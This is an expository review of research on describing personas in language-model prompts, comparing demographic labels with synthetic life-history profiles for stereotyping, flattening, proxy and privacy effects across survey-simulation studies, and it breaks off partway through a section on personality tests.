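# Synthetic life-history profiles in place of demographic labels in language-model personas

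## What persona context is, and two ways to describe a person

Persona context is text in a language model's input that describes a person the model should speak as, simulate or address. Recent research uses two alternative ways of writing it. A demographic label names a group the person belongs to, based on a trait such as age, gender, race, religion or nationality. A life-history profile omits those labels and describes the person's schooling, life events, economic circumstances and tastes. Some researchers prefer life histories, especially invented ones, because they expect them to reduce stereotypes in the model's answers and avoid exposing real people.

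### How a description changes the output

A large language model is a conditional probability distribution over text. Given a run of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the run, and the process repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. A model might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". Persona context, a description of a person in the prompt, works the same way on a larger scale. It makes some continuations more probable and others less, without changing the model's parameters.

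*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting human text well requires modelling the people in it, which may explain why a persona description can produce anything resembling a person. In one example, a short story partly written by a model, Linda wants a reference from David for a job he secretly wants too, and he gives her a lukewarm one. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of a modern chatbot's behaviour this explains. The case for life histories depends only on the narrower claim that a description steers the model towards patterns it learned from text about people.

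No description covers everything the model will have to write about. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the model fills the gaps from its training data, which contains a vast number of characters from novels, screenplays, biographies and news. They compare the process to a game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start, but a model only makes each reply fit the earlier ones, so regenerating the final reveal may produce a different object. Any details of a persona that the text doesn't specify are unsettled in the same way.

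An idealised formula makes the point sharper. Let *c* be the persona context, *q* a question, *a* an answer, and *h* any full life history compatible with *c*. Then

$$P(a \mid c, q) = \sum_h P(h \mid c)\, P(a \mid h, q)$$

This sum is a way to understand where an answer comes from, whether or not the network computes it. The weights P(*h* | *c*) reflect how training text associates lives with descriptions, which may be very different from what a census would show. When *c* is a single line, those associations mostly determine the answer.

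*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how much language models fill in about a person. Twelve models were given three facts about a user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and asked for things like a dating profile, a gift suggestion or a description of the user's apartment. Another model then classified every claim about the user by how well the three facts supported it. A human annotator checked 400 of these classifications and agreed with 89.8% of them. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. Most of these were arbitrary inventions, which made up 31.1% of all claims on average, while another 10.5% rested on an occupational or demographic stereotype. Models also add demographic details when the input mentions none. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models that received only answers to a personality test produced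 people with an average age of 28 to 32, mostly in big American cities.

The obvious remedy is to write more. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) argue that a long life story constrains the persona narrowly, including traits that nobody thought to list. In terms of the formula, more text rules out more lives. That seems right, but the relevance of the details may also matter. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, unsupported claims made up 57.8% of the apartment descriptions but only 27.0% of the gift suggestions, even though both were based on the same three facts. A hobby is more useful for choosing a gift than for describing a kitchen. Sun and colleagues always used exactly three facts, so their results don't show how fast invention falls as a description grows.

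### Four uses

People write persona context for at least four purposes, and what counts as a mistake differs between them.

The most popular use of persona context is probably playing a character. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 20 million active users for Character.AI, a platform where users build and share chatbots. A creator has to supply only a name and a greeting, but can add a fuller description. The character may be a real person, a figure from fiction or someone new. Users often want the model to fill in the character from archetypes. For example, a user who sets up a mafia boss wants it to act the way mafia bosses do in stories.

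Simulating survey respondents is more demanding because the distribution of their answers has to be right. Each simulated respondent may sound believable while the sample as a whole is wrong about how many people hold an opinion, or how much they disagree. Argyle and colleagues built one simulated respondent for each real participant in several American surveys, using first-person labels such as "Racially, I am white." In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) describe a newer platform that offers a pool of 35,000 model-written life histories for the same purpose.

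A third use is generating training data for other models. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated over 740,000 personas and used them to rewrite the user's side of existing conversations, which yielded about 1.24 million new ones in 85 languages. The personas are meant to make the data more varied, but the generator (the model or sampling procedure that produces the profiles) may produce profiles that are too similar. At first, the *PersonaFactory* generator most often made Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers.

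Finally, a system can adapt to a real user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot over five days. For one group, a model turned each participant's answers to an intake survey into a short persona summary, which the researchers put in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). A score of four out of five on a scale became a phrase like "often stays on task". Such a summary has to be true of one particular person, so an invented life history cannot stand in for the user, though it might help engineers test the system. The case for synthetic profiles therefore concerns the other three uses.

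Demographic labels are the more common way to describe a person in persona research. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found gender in 25, age in 19, race or ethnicity in 17 and economic status in five. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analyzed 83 prompts that ask a model to write personas and found that demographics made up 52% of the persona information requested.

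### One person, described twice

An invented person will serve as the example from here on. The first description is a line of demographic labels:

> You are a 46-year-old Hispanic woman and a Catholic.

The second has one sentence for each of four fields. The last field, cultural capital, is sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the skills, tastes, possessions and credentials that bring social advantage.

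- Education: You left community college one term short of an accounting certificate and finished it at night school eleven years later.
- Life events: Your family moved four times before you turned twelve, following your father's construction jobs, and at thirty-four you cut your working hours to look after your mother following her stroke.
- Socioeconomic position: You keep the books for a dental clinic, rent a two-bedroom apartment, and have savings that would cover about two months of bills.
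- Cultural capital: You read detective novels in two languages, sing in a church choir, and go quiet when colleagues compare wines.

We will call this person the bookkeeper. The profile gives no name, for a reason explained shortly, and is written in the second person to avoid "she".

Each description contains information that the other lacks or only hints at. Suppose someone asks the model, under each description, what it would do with a $500 tax refund. The label line doesn't mention money, so any particular answer has to come from what training text associates with middle-aged Hispanic Catholic women. With the profile, the model can base its answer on the bookkeeper's thin savings and sick mother. For a question about whether people have treated her differently because of her ethnicity, the label line has the relevant fact, which the profile at most hints at.

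### Stereotyping, flattening and proxies

Stereotyping means treating a supposed group tendency as a trait of the individual. Sun and colleagues point out that the tendency may be real, and that the error is applying group statistics to a person without evidence that they fit. If the labelled bookkeeper opposes abortion, that one answer is weak evidence of stereotyping, since many Catholic women do oppose it. Stereotyping becomes visible across many answers, when they exaggerate the differences between groups and vary too little within each group.

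Flattening is the loss of variety within a group when a model answers as its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, attribute it to training, which rewards a model for producing more likely text. This discourages less common answers and blurs the differences between, for example, Black women and White women when the prompt mentions only women.

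Exaggeration and flattening can occur together. In an invented example, 60% of one group and 50% of another support a policy. A model that answers yes for 95% of personas in the first group and 10% in the second has turned a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 85. It has also removed most of the disagreement inside each group. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share answering yes, and it falls from 0.24 to about 0.05 in the first group and from 0.25 to 0.09 in the second. In free-text answers, flattening can occur without exaggeration. For example, a hundred simulated bookkeepers might all give the same bland reason for their view, with nothing stereotypical about it.

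A profile without demographic labels can still reveal a person's group. A demographic proxy is a detail that names no group but makes membership of one more or less likely. First names are the clearest example, which is why the bookkeeper has none. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used North Carolina voter records to pick names with at least a 90% association with one combination of gender and ethnicity. Weaker signals can also be proxies. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) treats being a proxy as a matter of degree, measured by how accurately a feature can recreate a withheld attribute. Taste in music can be a proxy for race, and several details that seem harmless on their own can together form a proxy.

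Several details can together make a person's ethnicity much easier to guess. Suppose one person in five in a population is Hispanic, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a profile has three details that are each twice as common among Hispanic people as among everyone else. If the details are independent of one another within each group, the odds double three times, to 8 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 67%. Two languages, a church choir and a childhood spent following construction work might have a similar effect for the bookkeeper, though the true ratios would need measuring. Yu and colleagues depend on such signals. Their platform has a model read each life history and estimate probabilities for the person's age, race and other demographic traits, then uses those estimates to assemble a sample.

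### Synthetic does not mean non-identifying

A profile is synthetic if someone invented it or generated it with a statistical procedure, rather than recording the details of one real person. It is non-identifying if nobody could use it, alone or with other available information, to single out a real person.

The life stories of real people make rich persona context, but Moon and colleagues point out that they are expensive and that distributing the stories of living people raises privacy problems. Synthetic profiles are appealing because they seem to avoid both problems.

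Real information can still appear alongside invented text. Some of the conversations in Doan and colleagues' corpus began as real people's chat logs. Their method changes the voice but keeps the request, and it is designed to leave web addresses, numbers and quoted passages unchanged. If a user once pasted in a personal web page, and no earlier step removed it, the address would remain in the conversation even though the persona is wholly fictional.

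An invented profile can also match a real person by coincidence. If the bookkeeper is placed in a named small town with only one dental clinic, the profile may point to an actual employee and attribute to that person two months' savings and a mother with a stroke. Profiles written by a model can also describe real people. A model wrote the persona summaries that Akbulut and colleagues used, but each one described a real participant, drawing on answers about life events, hobbies and psychological traits. Such summaries are therefore not synthetic in the sense above.

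A persona that is not synthetic can still protect privacy. Argyle and colleagues took their labels from real respondents, but a line with only "white", "male" and "conservative" fits millions of Americans. If privacy is the only concern, a short line of labels can be safer than a detailed life history, even an invented one.

### The claim

*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) states the case for life histories most clearly. The system combines a personality profile with the four fields used for the bookkeeper. Meng and Chen describe the content of those fields as synthetic, non-identifying context that "guides behavior without demographic stereotyping".

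This statement makes two claims. One, about behaviour, is that the profile steers the model's answers without the exaggerated group differences and lost variety that stereotyping brings. Taken literally, that means no stereotyping at all. A weaker version, which is easier to test and perhaps all that most users need, is that a life history produces less stereotyping than labels would for the same people and questions. Evidence for either version has to come from the model's answers.

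The other claim, about privacy, is that the profile needs no private data and exposes nobody. The model's answers cannot establish this, because it depends on the profile's text, the material the generator drew from, and what else a reader could look up. Either claim can be true without the other. A real person's unedited life story might reduce stereotyping but expose that person completely, and the bookkeeper's label line exposes nobody but may still produce a caricature.

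## When demographic labels distort answers, and when they are needed

A life-history profile takes longer to write than a line of labels, and it leaves out facts that some questions depend on. Labels are therefore worth removing only if they would badly distort the answers in the task at hand. Much of the argument against labels is based on experiments with models from 2023, which are now obsolete, but tests on recent models have found some of the same faults.

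### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues asked people and models the same open-ended questions. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations and three disability categories. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. Each model gave 100 answers per identity and had to speak from that identity's perspective, for example as a Black woman living in America.

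The nine questions represented four reasons for naming an identity in a prompt:

- Contingent: the answer counts because of who gives it, as when a woman says what it is like to be a woman in America.
- Relevant: identity influences the answer without settling it, as with opinions on immigration.
- Subjective: the task has something like a correct answer, but people's backgrounds affect their judgement, as when they decide whether a message is toxic.
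- Coverage: the researcher wants a wide range of answers, for example about chatbots in therapy, and doesn't need them to match a real group.

Misportrayal, in this work, means that a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than members' own answers. The researchers expect this because people seldom state their race or gender when they write online, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people, who may well be sighted. A model trained on such text will associate the phrase with what outsiders say. To test this, the researchers also had participants answer as members of groups they didn't belong to, then used six measures of similarity to check whether the model's answers were closer to these imitations or to members' own answers.

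With six measures and four models, each identity had 24 comparisons on the contingent question. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' in 23 of them for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, the models again tended to be closer to outsiders for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but mostly not for White people. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border properly. The models did not show this tendency toward outsiders' answers on the subjective tasks. Members' and outsiders' answers were often statistically indistinguishable, so a model's being closer to the outsiders was sometimes not a meaningful difference.

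Flattening was more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant wrote about using both "he" and "they".

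A separate objection, that labels essentialise people, would apply even to an accurate model. Prompting by identity treats identity as the reason people answer differently, which can make group differences look innate. In a task about replying to a friend's post, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when prompted as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted as a White man, though the task had nothing to do with race. The objection seems strong here but much weaker for an opinion poll that reports results by race, because the researcher wants to measure differences between groups.

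Wang and colleagues also tried three remedies. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, with exceptions such as Llama-2 for Black men, but names helped less for White personas. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, turned GPT-4's output into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. For the coverage tasks, the researchers replaced the labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings or short descriptions written by crowdworkers. Every model could reach its widest coverage without race, gender, age or disability, and the crowdworkers' descriptions did best on three of the four models. Those descriptions are the closest thing in the study to a life-history profile, but the researchers compared them only with other prompts, so the result doesn't show whether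 they make a model answer like real people.

### What newer models do

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would share these faults if developers kept training them the same way. The prediction has held up for flattening. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents. Depending on the model and survey, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three models, did worst, making the gap between Democrats and Republicans 2.2 times as wide as in the human answers and shrinking the spread of opinion within each party to 41% of the human level. The comparison between models is a little unfair because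 GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the others answered them one at a time. Party is also an unusually strong cue, so age or race alone may distort answers less.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a similar loss of variety in 640 Korean personas. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education level and region picked the same pair of options on the original questionnaire 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents who shared all four traits. The personas run on GPT-6-sol also did no better than chance at reproducing the direction of differences between groups. Where the national survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, they showed the same difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, the reverse in 51 and a tie in the other 10.

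Bang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, or instructing personas to hold mixed views, made them follow the party line less, but mainly by making each persona inconsistent. With these remedies, personas on the open model Qwen3.8 had 33 to 59% of the test-retest reliability of people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. Adding individual detail worked better and did not require removing the labels. Each persona was also given invented traits, which were how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and on which issues they depart from their party. On the same survey, this method reached 95% of human reliability, and its errors in how opinions go together were about as large as those of the less reliable methods.

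### Changing how the prompt gives the label

Some of the distortion depends on how the prompt introduces the group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, crossed three ways of assigning a role with three ways of signalling the person's demographic group. The prompt assigned the role through a direct instruction ("You are..."), a third-person description ("Think of...") or an interview in which the persona has already stated its race and gender. It signalled the group with a plain label, a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname, such as Ms. Hernandez. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, each a pairing of ethnicity and gender. The researchers counted marked words, words that appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas.

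Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Black personas mentioned "resilience" less often, and non-White personas mentioned "heritage" less often. When an English prompt used a plain label, asking OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language. This almost never happened when the prompt used surnames instead.

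Fewer marked words may not mean a better simulation. Lutz and colleagues assume that self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender, and they didn't compare the models' self-descriptions with real people's, so a model that ignored the persona would have scored well. They did compare survey answers with real people's, and there names no longer did better than labels. For OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched people best, the average distance from human answers was 0.14 with a direct label, 0.14 with a name in an interview, and 0.12 with a label in an interview, so the best match kept the label and changed the format. Random answers scored 0.25, and two of the five models did worse than that. Names can also mislead for reasons unrelated to their use as demographic proxies. For example, one model took a surname common among Black Americans for that of a history enthusiast in Paris.

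A model can also stereotype through how it describes people. Psychologists have found that people describe behaviour more abstractly when it fits a stereotype than when it doesn't. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) had six models write short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who isn't, and a German with an unrelated trait. The models wrote as a plain assistant and as 11 labelled personas, such as a socialist or a member of Generation Z. The researchers scored each text for concreteness, specificity and use of negation.

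The personas hardly changed the scores. For stereotypical traits, Llama-3.1-70B's average concreteness score was 3.00 out of 5 when it wrote as an assistant, 3.00 under generational labels and 2.84 under political ones. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were abstract enough to convey stereotypes. That may be too strong, because the scores also barely differed between stereotypical and random traits, so the measure may not detect stereotyping in model-written text. It seems safer to conclude only that models writing as Millennials or members of Generation Z described their own generation in much the same way as models with other generational labels did, so the label didn't make them write like insiders.

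### Whom labels help

An average over groups can hide a label that works for some people and backfires for others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for this in 23 open-weight models. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, always on a five-point scale. A total of 971 people had rated the same texts and reported their gender, age, race and education, which made it possible to compare a model's spread of ratings with that of the group named in the prompt. If *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of the model's and the group's ratings at or below point *k*, the match is

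$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means all the ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. The effect of a label, Δ*s*, is the score with the label minus the score without it.

In one example, four women rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. When told it was a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. With no label, it favoured the middle and upper-middle ratings, which works out to a score of about 0.64. The label improved the score slightly, even though it concentrated the model's answers on one rating when the women disagreed.

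Over the whole dataset, the results depended on the model's training. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, moved closer to every group when the prompt named it. Instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, moved closer to White annotators and men but further from women and from Black and Asian annotators. Education did not fit this pattern neatly, since these models moved closer to people with only a high-school education and further from those with graduate degrees. The average shift away was largest for Black annotators, at 0.033, and on offensiveness it reached 0.087 for Black women.

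The label often shifted the models' ratings in a direction that had little to do with the group's own ratings. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label "Black" raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the label "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Labels also raised politeness ratings, which brought the models closer to people because the models had been rating emails as too impolite.

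Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the text that models learn from, but base models learn from that text too, and in these results labels helped them. Instruction tuning seems a likelier cause here, although the base models' answers started further from people's and had more room to improve. Wang and colleagues also found no misportrayal in annotation tasks, where Occhipinti and colleagues found harm. The two studies measured different things, since one compared free-text explanations and the other compared ratings, but it would be unwise to assume that labels are safe for annotation.

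The interview format didn't help the tuned models either. When Occhipinti and colleagues had the persona state its own race or age in an interview, the effect of the label became negative for all sixteen groups. Lutz and colleagues, by contrast, found that the format helped with self-descriptions and survey answers, so a format that helps in one task evidently needs to be tested again in another.

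### How far the effect of a label carries

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied that problem directly with 57 attributes, ranging from demographics to values and daily habits. They asked models to choose between answers A and B, changed one attribute in the persona from value *v* to value *w*, and recorded the change in log odds:

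$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid v)}{p(B \mid v)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid w)}{p(B \mid w)}$$

A change of 1 would take a model from choosing A half the time to choosing it about 73% of the time. The researchers measured these effects in seven pairs of small open models, each pair being one model before and after post-training, to see how much post-training strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

In some models the learned pattern predicted effects on new questions. But in 40 of 42 attempts to apply the pattern from one pair of models to another, with only its overall strength adjusted, it did worse than assuming that training had scaled every attribute equally. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant gains. Even within a single pair, when the prompt was reworded, relearning the pattern worked better than reusing it with a strength adjustment, in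 all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did little harm. A check that "Hispanic" causes no trouble in one model therefore needs repeating when the model or the wording changes.

When Zhou and colleagues inserted a one-line trait into a full persona profile, its effect in base models fell to between 2 and 10% of what it had been alone. If that holds for larger, tuned models, adding "Hispanic" to the bookkeeper's life history might do little harm or good. This is only suggestive, because the remaining effects were small enough for numerical precision to matter.

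A model's strong reaction to a demographic label does not show that its answers are accurate. On American survey questions, the models got the direction of differences between groups right 57 to 70% of the time, while two random halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time.

### The case for keeping labels

A prompt without demographic labels is not neutral. With no persona, the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to White annotators on average, and closest to college-educated annotators in every model. A model given an unlabelled life history could show the same default wherever the details don't suggest otherwise.

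Labels also supply much of whatever accuracy personas have. In the Korean experiment, GPT-6-sol's answers with no persona differed from the national survey by an average of 41 percentage points. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, which is still very large. When Jang and colleagues added a full narrative about the person's life, the gap was 31. The narrative sometimes changed answers drastically. Support for one position on climate technology fell from 76% to 12%, compared with 51% among real respondents. The experiment didn't test the narrative without the labels, but the results give no reason to expect a richer story to make labels redundant.

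Some questions can't be answered without the label, such as the earlier one about how people treat the bookkeeper because of her ethnicity. If the profile doesn't state her ethnicity, the model has to infer it from her life history, which is less reliable.

Representative samples need labels too, because a researcher can't fill a quota for older women without knowing which personas are older women. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that assigning personas to the wrong demographic group is a major reason simulated surveys differ from human answers. Using people's true demographics brought the results closer to human answers, even when the researchers used them only to assign personas to groups, not to write the personas. That suggests a compromise in which researchers keep the label in their records and give the model a life history instead.

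Labels become much more useful alongside real data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of real respondents needed to match it. When predicting how a subgroup would answer a survey question, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 27 members of that group. When the prompt also included the real result for the whole population, the model was as accurate as a sample of 163. Using that overall result as the prediction for every group, without a model, was as accurate as a sample of 15. Labels can still reduce accuracy when groups differ little. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result alone was as accurate as a sample of 179, while the best model without it was as accurate as a sample of 34.

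Survey data can help determine which labels to keep. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested six models on four surveys from the United States and Germany. Models with personas matched people's answers better on questions that divided the public than on questions where most people agreed, while models without personas showed the opposite pattern. Attributes chosen for their statistical relationship to answers in existing survey data also worked better than attributes that a language model picked as important. If race barely predicts answers to a question in real data, there is little reason to include it in the prompt.

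Demographic labels are most clearly needed in audits. Occhipinti and colleagues had to know the annotators' race and put it in the prompt to discover that labels hurt Black annotators. An audit of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups likewise has to vary the attribute and hold everything else fixed. Changing a label does this cleanly, while changing a name or school may also change the person's apparent class or age.

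### Four tasks

Wang and colleagues' four reasons for naming an identity can serve as a decision rule, with some changes to reflect the newer evidence.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how Hispanic women experience its billing office. The answer is contingent on the respondent's identity, so the label is indispensable, but a simulated answer is also hardest to defend in such cases. Wang and colleagues consider replacing people with models most serious here because a person's social position determines what is true, and their models' answers to such questions often sounded like an outsider's. The hospital should ask patients, though a labelled persona might first help it try out the wording of the questions.

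A newspaper estimating how support for paid family leave differs by ethnicity should keep the ethnicity label, because it has to report results by ethnicity. It should choose any other attributes from past survey data and include the real overall result in the prompt if one exists. Before publishing a gap between groups, it needs some human data to confirm which group is more supportive, because models often get this wrong.

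A company that wants a model to rate comments as different readers would has a subjective reason for using demographic labels. Wang and colleagues thought this use could be acceptable when human labelling would cost too much, but the later results on offensiveness are a reason for more care. The company could collect a few hundred ratings from each group, calculate Δ*s*, and use a label only where it brings the model's ratings closer to those of the group it names. For other groups, it would need human raters, because dropping the label only returns the model to its default.

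Finally, a team designing a budgeting app may want coverage, meaning it wants to find situations it has overlooked, and it can leave labels out. The bookkeeper's two months of savings and the hours she spends looking after her mother are more useful for devising test cases than "Hispanic" or "Catholic" would be. The label belongs in the prompt when the team suspects that a problem affects one group in particular, such as an identity check that rejects people with two surnames, because identity is then relevant to the answer.

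## What to put in a life-history profile

A team that leaves demographic labels out of its prompts, like the designers of the budgeting app, has to decide what to write instead. The life-history part of Meng and Chen's PsyAgent has 23 fields in four domains: educational trajectory, life experience, socioeconomic context and cultural capital. A fixed list lets researchers remove one domain at a time and see what changes, unlike the free-form life stories that Moon and colleagues use. It also makes it easy to see that a few of the fields nearly restate the labels they replace.

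### Education and life experience

The education domain covers the types and locations of a person's schools, their subjects, grades and awards, teaching style, influential teachers, and critical transitions such as changing majors or repeating a year. The bookkeeper's one sentence on education describes a critical transition. It is probably more useful than a list of grades because it records how she responded to a setback, which a model can apply to other setbacks. School locations are riskier to include because a named district can suggest the income and ethnicity of the families who live there.

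Life experience also has six fields: origins and mobility, roles such as part-time jobs or community service, significant events, travel, patterns of social interaction, and long-term interests. Origins and mobility includes birthplace, urban or rural upbringing, migration history and family structure. A birthplace nearly states nationality, which is a demographic label. If the bookkeeper's profile gave a village in Mexico as her birthplace, the model could readily infer that she is Hispanic. Her father's construction jobs and the family's four moves describe an unsettled childhood without naming a place, though they may still hint at a demographic group.

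The field for social interaction records whether someone prefers solitude or company, which is more or less a description of extraversion. So a profile with this field filled in will do well on a personality test for reasons that have little to do with the person's history.

### Socioeconomic context

The five socioeconomic fields are family composition, the cultural atmosphere at home, network capital, class identity and mobility trajectory. Family composition means the parents' jobs and education, and the household's income. Cultural atmosphere includes reading habits and how freely children could speak. Mobility trajectory is the direction the person has moved relative to their parents.

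These fields describe the family someone grew up in better than they describe an adult's present finances. None of them covers the bookkeeper's rent or her two months of savings, so the budgeting team would have to add fields for both.

Class identity is the most awkward field. Meng and Chen's examples include "working-class" and "small-town youth", which are group labels too, though less commonly used than race or gender. A model could caricature a working-class persona as easily as a Hispanic one. The bookkeeper's savings indicate her class without naming it, and they give the model a specific fact to reason from.

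Network capital means access to connections, mentors and institutions. It corresponds to what Bourdieu calls social capital in *The Forms of Capital* (1986). In his account, it depends on how many connections a person can draw on and how much capital each of them has. The connections' own capital matters in a profile because a persona with two hundred friends who are all short of money is in a different position from one whose employer could lend her $500.

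### Cultural capital

Bourdieu first used the idea of cultural capital to explain why children from different social classes do unequally well at school. He thought the most important investment in a child's education is what parents pass on at home, and that economists had missed it when they counted the money and time families spend on schooling. He distinguishes three forms of cultural capital.

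- Embodied capital consists of "long-lasting dispositions of the mind and body", such as a way of speaking or an eye for paintings. People have to acquire it themselves, over time, and Bourdieu compares this to getting a suntan, which nobody can do on another person's behalf.
- Objectified capital consists of cultural goods, such as books, pictures and instruments. A person can inherit a collection of paintings in a day, but the ability to appreciate it is embodied and does not come with the deeds.
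- Institutionalised capital consists of qualifications. An examination turns tiny differences in performance into a lasting one between the last candidate who passes and the first who fails. Self-taught people may know as much as graduates, but others can question their competence at any time.

The bookkeeper has some of each form of cultural capital. Her ability to read in two languages is embodied, and the novels are objectified. For eleven years she had most of an accounting education but no certificate, so an employer had only her word for it. She then earned a certificate at night school, which is institutionalised capital.

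PsyAgent's cultural domain has a field for each of Bourdieu's three forms of cultural capital, then adds taste, media habits and cultural consumption. These overlap with the first three, and degrees already appear under education. A shorter profile could therefore drop several of these fields without losing much.

Bourdieu's account has two consequences for anyone writing a profile. The first is that a skill or taste means little in a profile until the reader knows the setting, because the value of cultural capital is relative. Being able to read, for example, is worth more where few people can. "You go quiet when colleagues compare wines" is better than "you know little about wine" because it places the bookkeeper among people who value that knowledge.

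The other is less helpful to the case against labels. Bourdieu writes that embodied capital always keeps marks of how a person first acquired it, such as an accent typical of a class or region. He calls its transmission "the best hidden form of hereditary transmission of capital". He uses the concept to show how class persists without anyone naming it, so a list of tastes and manners will tend to reveal class, and perhaps region or ethnicity as well. For example, Meng and Chen's instructions list Bilibili and Douban under media habits. Both are Chinese platforms, so a persona who uses either is probably Chinese.

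### Adding personality and situation

The life history is one part of PsyAgent. Each persona starts with percentile scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A score of 80 for conscientiousness means the person is more conscientious than about 80% of people. Meng and Chen give these scores to Llama-3.3-70B and tell it to let the scores shape the text without mentioning them. The model then writes twelve sections of up to 512 tokens each, and it can see its earlier sections so that the story stays consistent.

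Four of the sections make up the life history. The other eight describe how the person behaves at work, with family, with friends, with strangers, alone, in romantic relationships, while learning and in public. Meng and Chen treat each of these settings as a set of roles and norms. Work, for example, includes reporting to a manager, correcting a subordinate and answering a client's complaint. When the profile is used, a fixed prompt combines the life history with the current setting. The bookkeeper could then be blunt with a supplier and careful with the dentist who employs her, while her personality stays the same.

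Meng and Chen also use the generated text to fine-tune small models, first training them to imitate it and then training them on pairs of a better and a worse version. They make the worse version in one of five ways: listing the trait scores, opening like an AI assistant, describing the wrong setting, contradicting the persona's level of extraversion, or cutting the answer to a short summary. None of the five produces a stereotyped version, so training on the pairs does not directly teach the models to avoid stereotypes.

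Meng and Chen expect less stereotyping because of how they designed the system. In their ethics statement, they write that they keep personality traits separate from demographic labels, review the norms for each setting, include stereotype checks, and prefer that the system ask for clarification when it is uncertain. They also instruct the generator that behaviour should not feel "mechanical or stereotypical". On privacy, they write that they filtered the generated text for personal information and offensive content and checked samples by hand. They add that anyone deploying such a system should obtain consent and let users inspect, edit and delete their profile fields.

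Separating traits from labels prevents one kind of stereotyping, in which a persona is agreeable because she is a woman. But stereotypes can still enter the life history, because the generator has to invent each person's background from their personality scores. It is instructed to use the traits to decide "what type of household they grew up in". If the generator associates anxiety with poverty, its anxious personas will tend to grow up poor. This is one of several ways that bias can enter a model-written biography.

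### What the personality tests found

The main test asks whether a model given a target personality will answer a questionnaire accordingly. The model rates 120 statements from 1 to 5 in character, and a scoring program converts the ratings into five percentiles. If *tᵢ* is the target percentile for trait *i* and *pᵢ* is the percentile that the answers earn, the score for one persona is

$$\text{ProfileAcc} = 100 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} |p_i - t_i|$$

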